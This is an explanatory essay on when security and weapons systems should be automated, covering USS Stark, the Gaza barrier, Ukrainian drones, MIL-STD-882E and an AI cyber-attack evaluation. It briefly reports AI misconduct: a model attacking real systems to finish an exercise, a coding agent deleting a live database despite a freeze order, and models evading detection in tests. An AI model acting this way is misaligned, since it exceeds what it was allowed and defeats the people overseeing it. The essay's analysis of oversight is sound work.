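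Attackers are also getting faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes how criminals used AI agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours. A security team that went home for the night could have missed the whole attack. This shows that defenders need to react quickly, but not that any particular automated defence would have stopped the theft.

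The evidence for consistency comes mostly from outside security. Scharre credits autopilots with making air travel safer, and thinks autonomous systems may well do better than people in normal conditions. People can also turn a minor fault into a disaster. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots took over an aircraft that was flying normally. They made a series of errors that stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. However, confusing automation and poor displays contributed to their errors.

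The argument that autonomous weapons would show more restraint than soldiers has the weakest support. A robot does not fear death or want revenge, so it could wait until an enemy fired before firing back, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could reduce civilian casualties for reasons like this. But *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the argument that autonomous weapons make wars more likely, and leaves open whether they would make wars worse or less bad. A weapon that harms fewer civilians per battle could still harm more in total if governments fight more battles because fewer of their own soldiers are at risk.

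A lack of fear also does not guarantee that a machine will hold back. Mythos 5 had no life to protect or enemy to hate, but it still attacked real systems to finish an exercise. Stumborg and colleagues propose that a military should use an autonomous system only if its advantages, including any reduction in civilian harm, justify the added risk. To show that they do, a military would have to compare the weapon with a trained crew in the same situations, including some where the right decision is not to fire.

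## The risks of declining to automate

A guard who patrols a depot alone with a torch runs no risk of being misled by software, but a thief can wait until she reaches the far end. Coole and colleagues therefore treat manual operation as a level with its own risks. Their guide lists questions for each band of the Edith Cowan scale, and those for manual systems cover only the risks of not adopting AI.

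### Twenty questions for a manual site

The list has 20 yes-or-no questions, including whether AI could reduce nuisance alarms or operators' workload and fatigue, whether the organisation lacks information that AI could provide, and whether staff face dangers that a robot or drone could face instead. Others concern slow responses to critical incidents, employees who misuse their access, and records that could help in a legal dispute.

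Most managers would answer yes to most of these, because the questions cover whether AI could help but not how much. A yes is a reason to stay manual for only one question, whether public opinion supports the decision to avoid AI. None covers whether another guard or a stronger fence would work better. The questions become more useful if a site's managers turn them into claims they can test.

| Risk of staying manual | Claim a site can test | Result that would count against it |
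|---|---|---|
| Missed information | Guards with software find more staged intrusions than guards without it | Both groups find the same number |
| Nuisance alarms | Software cuts harmless alarms without adding misses | Misses rise as alarms fall |
| Fatigue | Guards detect less late in a shift than early on | Detection stays level, or short breaks restore it |
| Staff in danger | Injuries per 1,000 call-outs fall when a robot goes first | Staff follow the robot in, and injuries stay the same |
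| Slow response | The time from first sign to locked gate falls | Most of the delay is the guard's walk, which software does not shorten |
| Poor records | Investigators can reconstruct more incidents | The logs exist, but nobody can search them |

Two of these risks, exposing people to harm and keeping poor records, can be reduced with little autonomy. Coole and colleagues call removing people from harm's way the "overwhelming benefit" of response drones and robots. But a guard who steers a robot towards a suspicious bag from a safe distance, making every decision herself, is just as well protected while the radio link holds. Good records also need little autonomy, but they help only if people can find them, which was not the case with the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab.

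### How long a guard can watch a screen

Security companies often claim that people lose concentration after watching screens for 20 minutes. The usual source is a 1999 guide to school security that Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the US Department of Justice. Green cited experiments at Sandia about 20 years earlier and wrote that after 20 minutes most people's attention had fallen "well below acceptable levels". The guide doesn't give detection rates or the number of participants, so readers cannot tell how far attention fell or what level was acceptable. A more precise version of the claim is that operators miss 45% of activity after 12 minutes and 95% after 22. Writers usually trace those figures to a 2002 article in an Australian trade magazine, which is a weak basis for such exact numbers.

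Better measurements date from the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer tick round a blank dial and pressed a key when it made a double jump, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. The decline soon levelled off and stayed far below 95%.

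A guard may do worse than Mackworth's volunteers, because she might see one real intruder a year instead of a signal every two and a half minutes. But guards can miss fewer signals without software if they take regular breaks. The volunteers missed about 24% of the jumps over two hours, and Mackworth found that half-hour rests prevented the decline in detection. Two people taking turns would therefore miss about a third fewer signals than one person watching alone.

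At a site with many cameras, having too many views to check is probably a bigger problem than fatigue. If the depot guard looks at each of 40 cameras for three seconds, she returns to the same one every two minutes. If an intruder is visible on one camera for 30 seconds, there is only about a 28% chance that she will look at that camera in time, however alert she is. Four guards with ten cameras each would catch nearly every such intruder, but three extra posts for 12 hours a night would add 252 hours of work a week, or more than six full-time jobs. A motion detector that brings the right camera to her screen could provide most of the same benefit for far less money, and she would still judge every picture herself.

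### The gun on USS *Stark*

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 American sailors. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and the attack was apparently a mistake. The *Stark* carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles at close range. In automatic mode, a Phalanx finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without waiting for approval, though its crew can halt it. This mode is at about level 6 of the Edith Cowan scale.

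The gun was on stand-by throughout the attack. The Department of the Navy (2018) has released its formal investigation, which reconstructs the final minutes.

| Minutes before the first hit | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 | The gun's operator left the control room to use the toilet |
| 11 | The ship's radar detected the aircraft |
| 6 | A radar operator asked to send a warning, and the officer in charge told him to wait |
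| 4 | The aircraft turned towards the ship, and nobody in the control room noticed |
| 2 | The aircraft fired its first missile, and the officer noticed the turn |
| 1 | The aircraft fired its second missile, and the crew radioed two warnings |

The crew never fired a weapon. The case is good evidence that a defence can fail when it depends on several people paying attention at the same time. In automatic mode, nobody would have had to recognise the attack or find the missing operator.

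The case is weaker evidence that automatic mode would have saved the ship. According to an analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, the gun might have stopped both missiles if it had been on automatic and the ship had turned its side to the attacker. The missiles arrived near the edge of the area the gun could cover. The gun also had a known fault, which the captain had not formally reported: a wrongly connected wire sometimes made it fail one of its tests. The crew had not fired it in practice since March.

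The captain gave a slightly different account. He said he had kept the gun in manual mode and did not have time to switch it to automatic, according to the Associated Press' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Investigators suspected a malfunction but had no evidence that the gun was unable to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes the Navy's conclusion that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed".

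Better manual work might have been enough to protect the ship. It could have launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses a missile's radar, within seconds if the crew had armed the launchers earlier. Three days before the attack, another Iraqi fighter had come within 39 miles of the destroyer USS *Coontz*. That crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship, loaded a missile and armed the chaff. The aircraft never turned towards the *Coontz*, so nobody knows whether these preparations would have worked, but they show that a crew could get ready to fight without letting a machine open fire.

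The *Stark* case also complicates the guide's question about nuisance alarms. The ship had an automated warning for incoming missiles, but the sailor at the electronic warfare console had silenced its audible alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other work.

The Navy could not safely have left every gun on automatic either. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* was in automatic mode when it fired at chaff from the battleship USS *Missouri* and hit the *Missouri*. Nobody died, but the same error near a passenger ship could have been a disaster. A commander has to weigh the chance of a surprise attack against the chance of a mistaken shot, and both change with the traffic nearby.

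### Drones that lose their operator

Unlike the *Stark*'s crew, who could have used their gun but did not do so in time, a drone pilot whose radio link fails cannot control the drone.

Both armies in Ukraine jam the links between small attack drones and the pilots who steer them using live video from the drones' cameras. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian drones of this kind failed to reach their targets, depending on the stretch of front and the pilot's skill. Jamming caused only some of these failures.

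If a drone loses its link to the pilot, software can complete the attack by following a target the pilot has marked. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would use about seven drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it. Such figures come largely from people who make or use the drones and may overstate the improvement, but even half of it would matter a great deal.

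This is a strong argument for automating the steering, but not for letting the drone choose its target. The pilot has already chosen the target, so the weapon is still semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. However, the pilot cannot call off the attack once the link is gone, so no human supervises the steering for those last seconds.

Some drones avoid radio jamming by trailing a thin glass fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The spool adds weight and limits range, and the fibre can snag or break. Even so, a fair test of self-guiding software has to include fibre-guided drones, because comparing the software only with a radio-controlled drone under heavy jamming makes it look more necessary than it is.

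### What people can still stop on a computer network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to measure how well AI models can attack them without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results from its hardest network so far, Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

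| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which doesn't prove that it always succeeds, because a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result. But an attacker who can try again for $168 doesn't need the model to succeed every time.

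These times are a serious problem for an organisation whose security staff work office hours. If GPT-6.2 Astra began an attack at 5 p.m. on a weekday and took the median time, it would finish at about 8.25 the next morning, before the staff arrived at nine. A weekend gives an attacker 64 hours, which is also enough for the slower model.

Fifteen hours is a long time for a team that watches its network day and night. A person can approve isolating a suspicious computer in ten minutes, so the attack would not be too fast for human approval if the team got an early alert. The test cannot show whether it would get one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, that the model's safeguards were off and that a setup error gave it a head start. AISI has said more generally that its test networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools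 and any penalty for setting off alerts.

A separate evaluation suggests that a watchful team would have a chance of detecting an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks but only 52% in tasks that involved evading detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 51%, so the newer model was better at attacking networks but barely better at hiding. If an attack needed five risky steps and the model had a 52% chance of hiding each one independently, defenders would notice at least one step about 96% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because real steps are not independent and a model that hides one step well may hide the others too.

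Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although GPT-6 Astra later got through Zero Energy. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the targets differed and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But a company should not assume that following good practice makes it safe.

Defenders also have options that involve no autonomous response. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the tests in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises its advice, which is that organisations should expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Exposing fewer systems is a passive defence. Installing fixes that quickly is hard to do by hand across thousands of computers, but a scripted installer can do it, and a person can reverse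 an update that causes trouble.

This advice matches the attacks that the agency has seen. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of fixes from software makers. Two months later the NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The criminals relied mostly on cheap open models or illegal resellers, rather than the strongest models with their safeguards removed. For now, ordinary maintenance would stop many of these attacks, though *Zero Energy* suggests that it will stop fewer as stronger models spread.

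In September the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason is that a criminal whose agent crashes a stolen server loses almost nothing, whereas a hospital whose agent shuts down the wrong server may harm patients. Defenders therefore have good reason to accept some delay to make fewer mistakes, even when the attacker is moving quickly.

### The barrier around Gaza

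In December 2021 Israel completed a barrier of about 65 kilometres along its border with Gaza that cost around $1.1 billion. It combined a steel fence and an underground wall with cameras, radar and other sensors. Soldiers in control rooms could remotely fire machine guns mounted on the barrier.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on communications towers and guns, then broke through the fence in dozens of places. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Within days, Israeli security officials told The New York Times that commanders had trusted the barrier so much that they had moved troops elsewhere.

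This is strong evidence against a common argument for automation, that a site with good sensors needs fewer people nearby. Fewer people were needed while the towers worked, but when the towers failed, the cameras and guns failed with them, and too few soldiers were close enough to respond. Cameras that share a tower can all fail at once, just as drones with the same software can all make the same mistake.

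The attack is poor evidence about highly autonomous weapons, because a soldier had to fire each gun. Hamas attacked the guns as well as the towers, which weakens the argument that guns able to fire without a link would have kept working. A gun that fires at anyone near the fence would also have endangered farmers and protesters during the rest of the year.

More information might not have helped either. Israeli officers had obtained a Hamas attack plan more than a year earlier and judged it too ambitious for the group. Soldiers who watched the cameras had reported unusual training near the fence. The guide's question about missing information rests on the assumption that people will act on what they learn, which did not happen here.

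### Fear of falling behind

The most common reason for governments to automate is that a rival will, but fear of a race to automate can start one that neither side wants.

In a simple example, two countries are each deciding whether to let weapons select their own targets. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If both go ahead, each gets 1, because the weapons cancel each other out and accidents become more likely. If only one goes ahead, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected benefit of holding back is 3*p*, and that of going ahead is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than one half.

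Both countries would prefer mutual restraint, but each will go ahead if it thinks the other probably will. Mistaken intelligence can have the same effect as a real threat. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and satellite pictures later showed that the United States was ahead. Public commitments to move faster, such as the American memorandum of June 2026 on military AI, probably lower other governments' estimates of *p*.

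The result depends on the payoffs. If going ahead alone were worth 4 instead of 2, each country would do better by going ahead whatever the other did, and reassurance would not be enough. They would need an agreement that each could verify, which is hard because a change of orders can turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one. The argument also applies only to rivals who react to each other. A ransomware gang, for example, will not slow down because a hospital does.

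Companies that sell automation benefit from urgency, because a worried customer buys sooner and asks fewer questions. Their warnings may still be true, but AISI's results deserve more weight than a brochure, partly because the institute sells no security products. A depot owner can test a seller's claim by running the software on a month of the depot's own footage, including staged break-ins, and comparing its results with a second guard's on the same nights. A seller who says there is no time for this trial should have to explain what is likely to happen during that month.

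### Refusing all automation, or only the highest levels

People who reject autonomous weapons seldom want to get rid of motion sensors. Their opponents often cite cases such as the USS *Stark* in reply, but those cases show the dangers of refusing something other than autonomous weapons.

| Evidence | Against refusing all automation | Against refusing only levels 8 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Watching many screens | Strong, because one guard cannot watch 40 cameras | None, because a guard can judge each alert |
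| USS *Stark* | Strong, though a more alert crew might also have coped | Weak, because a crew can halt a gun in automatic mode |
| Jamming in Ukraine | Strong for steering, less so where fibre works | Moderate, but only for steering to a target a person has chosen |
| Zero Energy | Strong for alerts and for containment outside working hours | Weak, because the attacks took hours |

The Gaza barrier is evidence for the opposite conclusion in the first column, because it shows what can happen when sensors replace people instead of helping them. It has little relevance to the second column.

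The case against refusing all automation is therefore good, and most of it concerns sensing, processing and reversible actions. Coole and colleagues recommend adopting AI more readily where failure does little harm or other layers of defence remain, and less readily as the consequences grow. By that standard, it is harder to justify keeping fence patrols manual than keeping a human in charge of firing a weapon.

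A level 6 system already acts at once, and differs from level 8 mainly in that a person can override it. The need for speed therefore does not justify level 8, even when seconds matter. If the depot guard is asleep, the gates lock just as quickly at either level. Removing her override saves time only if she would have used it, so an owner needs another reason to remove it, such as a link that an enemy can jam or a thief who could force her to open the gates.

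## Rating the risk and setting the level

The same level of autonomy can apply to a car park barrier and a missile battery, so the level alone does not determine the risk. To rate the risk, an assessor also has to consider at least how much harm a mistake could do. The US armed forces have a table for this, and researchers have written long lists of questions. Someone then has to choose the level of autonomy, and may need to change it while the system is running.

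### The American military standard

American military engineers rate hazards with MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which divides accidents into four categories of severity. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, while a negligible one would cause a minor injury at most and cost less than $100,000. For most equipment, engineers also estimate how likely the accident is, then use a table to rate the risk as high, serious, medium or low based on severity and likelihood.

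Rating risk by severity and likelihood works badly for software. Engineers can count how often a type of valve has failed, but a program is usually written for one purpose, so it has no such record. The standard therefore replaces likelihood with the amount of control the software has. Each combination of control and severity has an index from 1 to 5, and a lower index means more work for the developers.

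| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can safely intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism, or gives a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
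| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another device must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent back-ups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and gives no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they can leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing. If a programme skips the work for index 1, its manager must record a high risk, then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. Without this rule, untested software could look safe because nobody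 had found anything wrong with it.

Suppose the freight depot's motorised gates are heavy enough to crush someone. Software that closes them at once, with no safety device, has an index of 1. Adding a separate pressure sensor that stops the gates would move the software to category 2, but its index would still be 1. If a guard had to complete each command and the system had independent back-ups, the index would be 2. With a weaker motor that could at worst cause an injury needing a few days off work, the index would be 3 even with nobody supervising, so here reducing the possible harm saves more testing than adding a person.

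The standard also ranks remedies from most to least effective: designing out the hazard, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding safety devices, providing warnings, and using signs, procedures and training. Engineers should avoid relying on the last group alone if an accident could be catastrophic or critical. An order telling the guard to check every picture carefully is a procedure, so it falls in this least effective group.

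"Autonomous" has yet another meaning here. Even a simple scripted program that drops a steel shutter whenever a sensor trips would be in category 1 if nothing could stop the shutter in time. A missile alarm like the one a sailor silenced on USS *Stark* would count as semi-autonomous, because the crew could die if it failed to sound. Scales based on whether a person or the machine acts would give that alarm a low level, which would not reflect the danger of missing a missile.

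According to the text, the criticality table "is not an assessment of risk". The index determines how hard developers must look for faults, but two programs with the same index could fail at very different rates. Analysing code is also less useful for software that learns from examples, because its behaviour depends largely on numbers set in training. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes an Army safety office's efforts to adapt its methods to such software while the Army wants new equipment quickly. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the standard for giving little detail on which remedies suit each level of risk, and proposes using a car safety standard alongside it.

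The current edition combines the 2012 text with an amendment of September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). A supplement to the Department of the Air Force's safety rules (2026), dated 1 May, still cites it. DeLuca and Vega explain in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that the amendment covers civilian harm and that a technical group has since identified 62 gaps in the standard. The Pentagon's standardisation council would have to approve a new edition.

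### Lists of questions

Coole and colleagues wrote a checklist for each band of the Edith Cowan scale. Each list above the manual band includes the questions from the lists below it. A manager answers about 30 questions for an integrated system and about 135 for an autonomous one, including some repeats. One of the first 30 is whether another supplier could maintain the product. The automated band adds the question of whether criminals could exploit a fail-safe mode to get into a building, and the semi-autonomous band adds whether anyone could turn the product into a weapon.

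Two important questions first appear in the autonomous band, which is too late. One is whether a human override might fail, but the scale already provides an override at levels 6 and 7, in the two bands below. The other is about complacent operators, and complacency matters most when a person is still supposed to be checking. A manager who buys a level 6 system should ask both questions.

The answers do not add up to a rating. "Yes" is a good sign for some questions and a bad sign for others, and a few, such as how often the product will need upgrading, have no yes-or-no answer. Managers can use the lists to start a useful discussion, but not to judge whether one product is riskier than another.

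Stumborg and colleagues built a longer list for the US Navy from almost 200 documents, including campaign papers against autonomous weapons and military targeting manuals. They collected 4,641 concerns, removed duplicates and anything nobody could test, and arranged the remaining 565 under 13 "dimensions". Besides legal accountability and two kinds of log, the dimensions cover:

- shared terminology
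- the degree of autonomy and whether the mission needs it
- command and control
- people and objects protected from attack
- teamwork between people and machines
- testing and training
- the length and area of a mission
- civil rights

One question is whether the system can report a malfunction to its operator. A commander who expects the enemy to jam the radio link may have to answer no, and must then reduce or accept the risk. The research centre CNA (2021) suggests that buyers turn such questions into contract terms that testers can check.

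The team left the questions unranked because their importance depends on the mission. Only two of the documents mentioned recognising surrender, for example, yet failing to recognise it could mean killing someone who has given up. But a commander who spent one minute on each of the 565 questions would need more than nine hours. The team expected users to select the questions that matter to them, and making that selection takes much of the expertise a checklist is supposed to supply.

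Liu and colleagues rate an AI agent as high-risk if it gets the top score on any one of twelve dimensions. This rule prevents a good average from hiding an action nobody can undo, but it may also make the high-risk tier too large to be useful. If each dimension had an independent 10% chance of a top score, about 72% of agents would be high-risk, and their owner would still not know which to deal with first.

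### When approval is worth the delay

None of these methods calculates whether a person should approve each action or only be able to override it. The following model does, but it is only an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions:

Expected loss = *n·e·(1 − c)·h* + *n·d·k*

Here *n* is the number of decisions, *e* the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors a person catches in time, and *h* the harm from each uncaught error. The delay per decision is *d* seconds, and *k* is the harm from each second of delay. If a system makes 1,000 decisions and 2% are wrong, it makes 20 errors.

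| | Approval before action | Override after action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught in time | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Delay per decision | 60 seconds | 1 second |
| Uncaught errors | 4 | 16 |
| Total delay | 60,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| Expected loss | 4*h* + 60,000*k* | 16*h* + 1,000*k* |

Approval prevents 12 harmful errors but adds 59,000 seconds of delay. It is therefore better when *h* is more than about 4,900*k*, that is, when one uncaught error does more harm than about 82 minutes of delay.

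At the depot, a waiting lorry might cost a penny a second, so the threshold is about £49. If a wrongly locked gate only holds up a lorry for an hour, the harm is £36 and an override is better. If the locked gate could cause an injury costing £10,000, approval is much better.

The threshold depends on the error rate but not on the number of decisions. If engineers cut the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, approval is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than nearly 14 hours of delay. People also tend to check less carefully when errors are rare. If they then catch only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to about 27 hours. An owner should therefore recalculate the threshold after a major software update, using a measured catch rate.

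The model treats every second of delay as equally harmful, but many security decisions have a deadline, and a 60-second approval is useless against a missile that will hit in 30. It gives 16 unrelated errors the same weight as one fault that causes 16 in a row, although Scharre's argument about damage was that a fast system can keep repeating a mistake until someone stops it. It also leaves out correct proposals that the guard wrongly refuses and threats that the software misses, for which she never sees a proposal. Nor does it account for an attacker, who could change the numbers by setting off hundreds of proposals to wear her out.

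The model also leaves out who suffers the loss. The depot's owner gains from faster gates, while the electrician trapped behind them bears most of the harm. An owner who counts only the company's costs will choose too high a level of autonomy.

### Limits for each kind of action

The threshold depends on the harm an error can do, so a single level for a whole product will be wrong for some of its actions. Ghanem proposes a separate limit for each class of action in cyber security. At level 0 of this scale a person does the work, at level 1 the machine only advises, and at level 2 it needs approval to act. At level 3 it acts within limits that a person has set in advance, and someone can veto or halt it. At level 4 it acts without live supervision.

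| Action | Highest level | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rank security alerts and remove duplicates | 4 | The software changes nothing on the network |
| Block a suspicious source | 3 | The block expires automatically |
| Isolate a working computer | 3, otherwise 2 | Level 3 only if staff have tested automatic restoration |
| Run a test attack on live systems | 2 | A person authorises each target |
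| Change the limits themselves | None | The accountable owner decides |

Five properties determine the limit: how severe an error would be, whether anyone can reverse the action, how much time there is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important. In a publicised trial in 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze changes. The operators reversed the deletion by restoring the data from a snapshot.

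Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its harm. Hospital staff can unlock a doctor's account in three minutes, but they may not be able to undo the harm to a patient whose records the doctor couldn't open. An assessor should consider both how quickly harm begins and how quickly staff can restore the system.

The proposal leaves each organisation to define "low" and "high", so two hospitals could follow it and set different limits for the same action. It is also inconsistent about actions that are urgent and irreversible but easy to check. The definition of level 3 covers only reversible actions with limited consequences, while the rule for assigning levels would let a good independent check make up for irreversibility. Following the definition is safer, because even a good check sometimes fails.

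### Changing the level during operation

Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2026), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, write about protecting ships and aircraft from cyber attack. In *Self-Healing by design*, they propose adjusting the level of autonomy while a system runs. The level depends on the owner's risk appetite (how much risk they will accept) and possibly on the system's health (whether it is behaving as designed). At the low level, the protective software mainly keeps logs. At the medium level, it makes some changes itself and needs approval for others. At the high level, it acts and adapts without help.

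Their demonstration is a program for steering a vehicle, with a detailed main display and a simpler back-up. The protective software regularly restarts each display from a clean copy, which removes some kinds of malicious code even if nobody has detected them. Restarting the main display at the wrong moment could be dangerous, so the user sees a countdown and can postpone the restart, though not indefinitely. If the user has switched to the back-up, the software also delays restarting the back-up, because the switch may mean the main display is unreliable. The demonstration shows that engineers can build such rules, but not whether the rules stop attacks.

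Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, suggest something similar for spacecraft, with several modes that have different safety margins. Stumborg and colleagues would raise or lower autonomy with the commander's tolerance for risk.

Deciding what should happen is harder when the system itself is under attack, because a fast response is most useful then but the software may no longer be trustworthy. One solution is to reduce the authority of the suspect component while a separate one carries out reversible actions, such as a restart. The software could lower its own level automatically, but only a person should be able to raise it. Otherwise, an attacker who already controlled the software might gain more authority for it by faking a healthy reading.

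Reducing a system's autonomy automatically can also create risks. A thief could blind two cameras so that the depot's gates needed the guard's approval to operate, then climb the fence while she was away from her desk. The owner has to decide in advance whether the gates should stay open or closed if the guard doesn't answer.

### Certification and permission to use a weapon

Certifying a system means checking evidence that its design meets the requirements. Authorising it means allowing particular people to use it for a particular purpose at a particular level. A certified weapon may still be unsuitable for use in a crowded street, and a commander's permission does not replace missing tests. Hobbs and colleagues also separate autonomy level, which describes who does what, from readiness, which describes how mature the technology is.

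A certificate applies to a particular design. Hobbs and colleagues explain that NASA runs its qualification tests once for each design, however many copies it builds. Software that changes every week does not fit this arrangement. Its maker could repeat a fixed set of safety tests for each update and seek a new certificate only when the update affects what the system can do or where it can operate.

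Stumborg and colleagues list four checks on new American autonomous systems before commanders receive them in large numbers: the senior review for weapons that need it, developmental tests, tests in realistic conditions, and trials by specialist squadrons. When they wrote in December 2021, the senior review had existed for nine years, but nobody had put forward a weapon that needed it, so there was no record from which to judge whether it prevented accidents.

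Congress may add further requirements. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) would make it Pentagon policy to maximise the use of autonomy where practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Armed Services Committee included largely similar language in its draft defence bill on 10 June. The two aims conflict when a drone loses its radio link, because nobody can then oversee it continuously. The Pentagon would have to decide whether such a drone must abandon its attack.

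### Layers and a way back to manual

A site can tolerate a higher level of autonomy if a mistake has to get past several defences. Finner and colleagues recommend protection at every level of a large system, with fast local software that repairs components and a slower central team that investigates using wider information. As with two human reviewers, the layers help most if they fail for different reasons.

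Manual operation can be the last layer only if it still works. Coole and colleagues' checklists include whether a site can switch back to "manned" operation and keep staff trained for it, but a yes on the checklist is weak evidence that it can. The depot's guard can turn the software off in seconds, but watching 40 cameras properly takes about four people. If the owner cut the other three posts after buying the software, the site can no longer fall back on manual operation.

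A drill would reveal the problem. The manager could switch off the software on an ordinary night, stage an intrusion, and time how long the staff take to notice it and close the gates by hand. Ghanem also recommends using exercises to log how long it takes to halt a system. The drill should include switching the software back on, because the gates could close on someone if it restarts with an outdated picture of the yard.

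### Whether any of these methods reduces incidents

There is no good evidence yet that any of these methods reduces incidents. Ghanem reports no new experiment, Finner and colleagues built a demonstration, and Liu and colleagues worked through an example. Stumborg and colleagues asked experts to comment on their list, which can reveal missing questions but not whether the list prevents accidents. The military standard has been used for far longer, but its criticality table does not include accident rates for each index.

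The records needed for a comparison may not exist either. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's plan to report and track AI incidents across the Pentagon as the first of its kind. The plan was still a proposal in June.

Even with good records, a trial is slow when accidents are rare. Suppose 20 depots adopt a method and 20 similar ones do not, and a depot normally has one serious incident every ten years. If the method halved that rate, the 40 depots would have a total of about three incidents a year. Researchers would need nearly 70 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and collecting that many would take more than 20 years.

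Managers can use planted errors, drills and refusal rates to find out more quickly whether a safeguard is working. If a machine is wrong 2% of the time and a guard approves 1,000 proposals in a row, she has probably let about 20 errors through. Ghanem treats an operator who never overrides a fallible machine as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its work. However, a site that does well in every drill could still suffer an attack that nobody rehearsed.

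Ghanem claims that, when there are many actions, checking a sample afterwards catches more errors than approving each one. This would be fairly quick to test. Suppose a system takes 2,000 actions and 40 are wrong. A perfect check of one action in ten would find about four errors, while a tired guard who reviewed every action but caught only 20% of the errors would stop eight. The sample could still do better if one discovery led staff to a fault behind many of the errors. A fair trial would therefore include both repeated faults and isolated mistakes, and count the harm done before staff corrected them.
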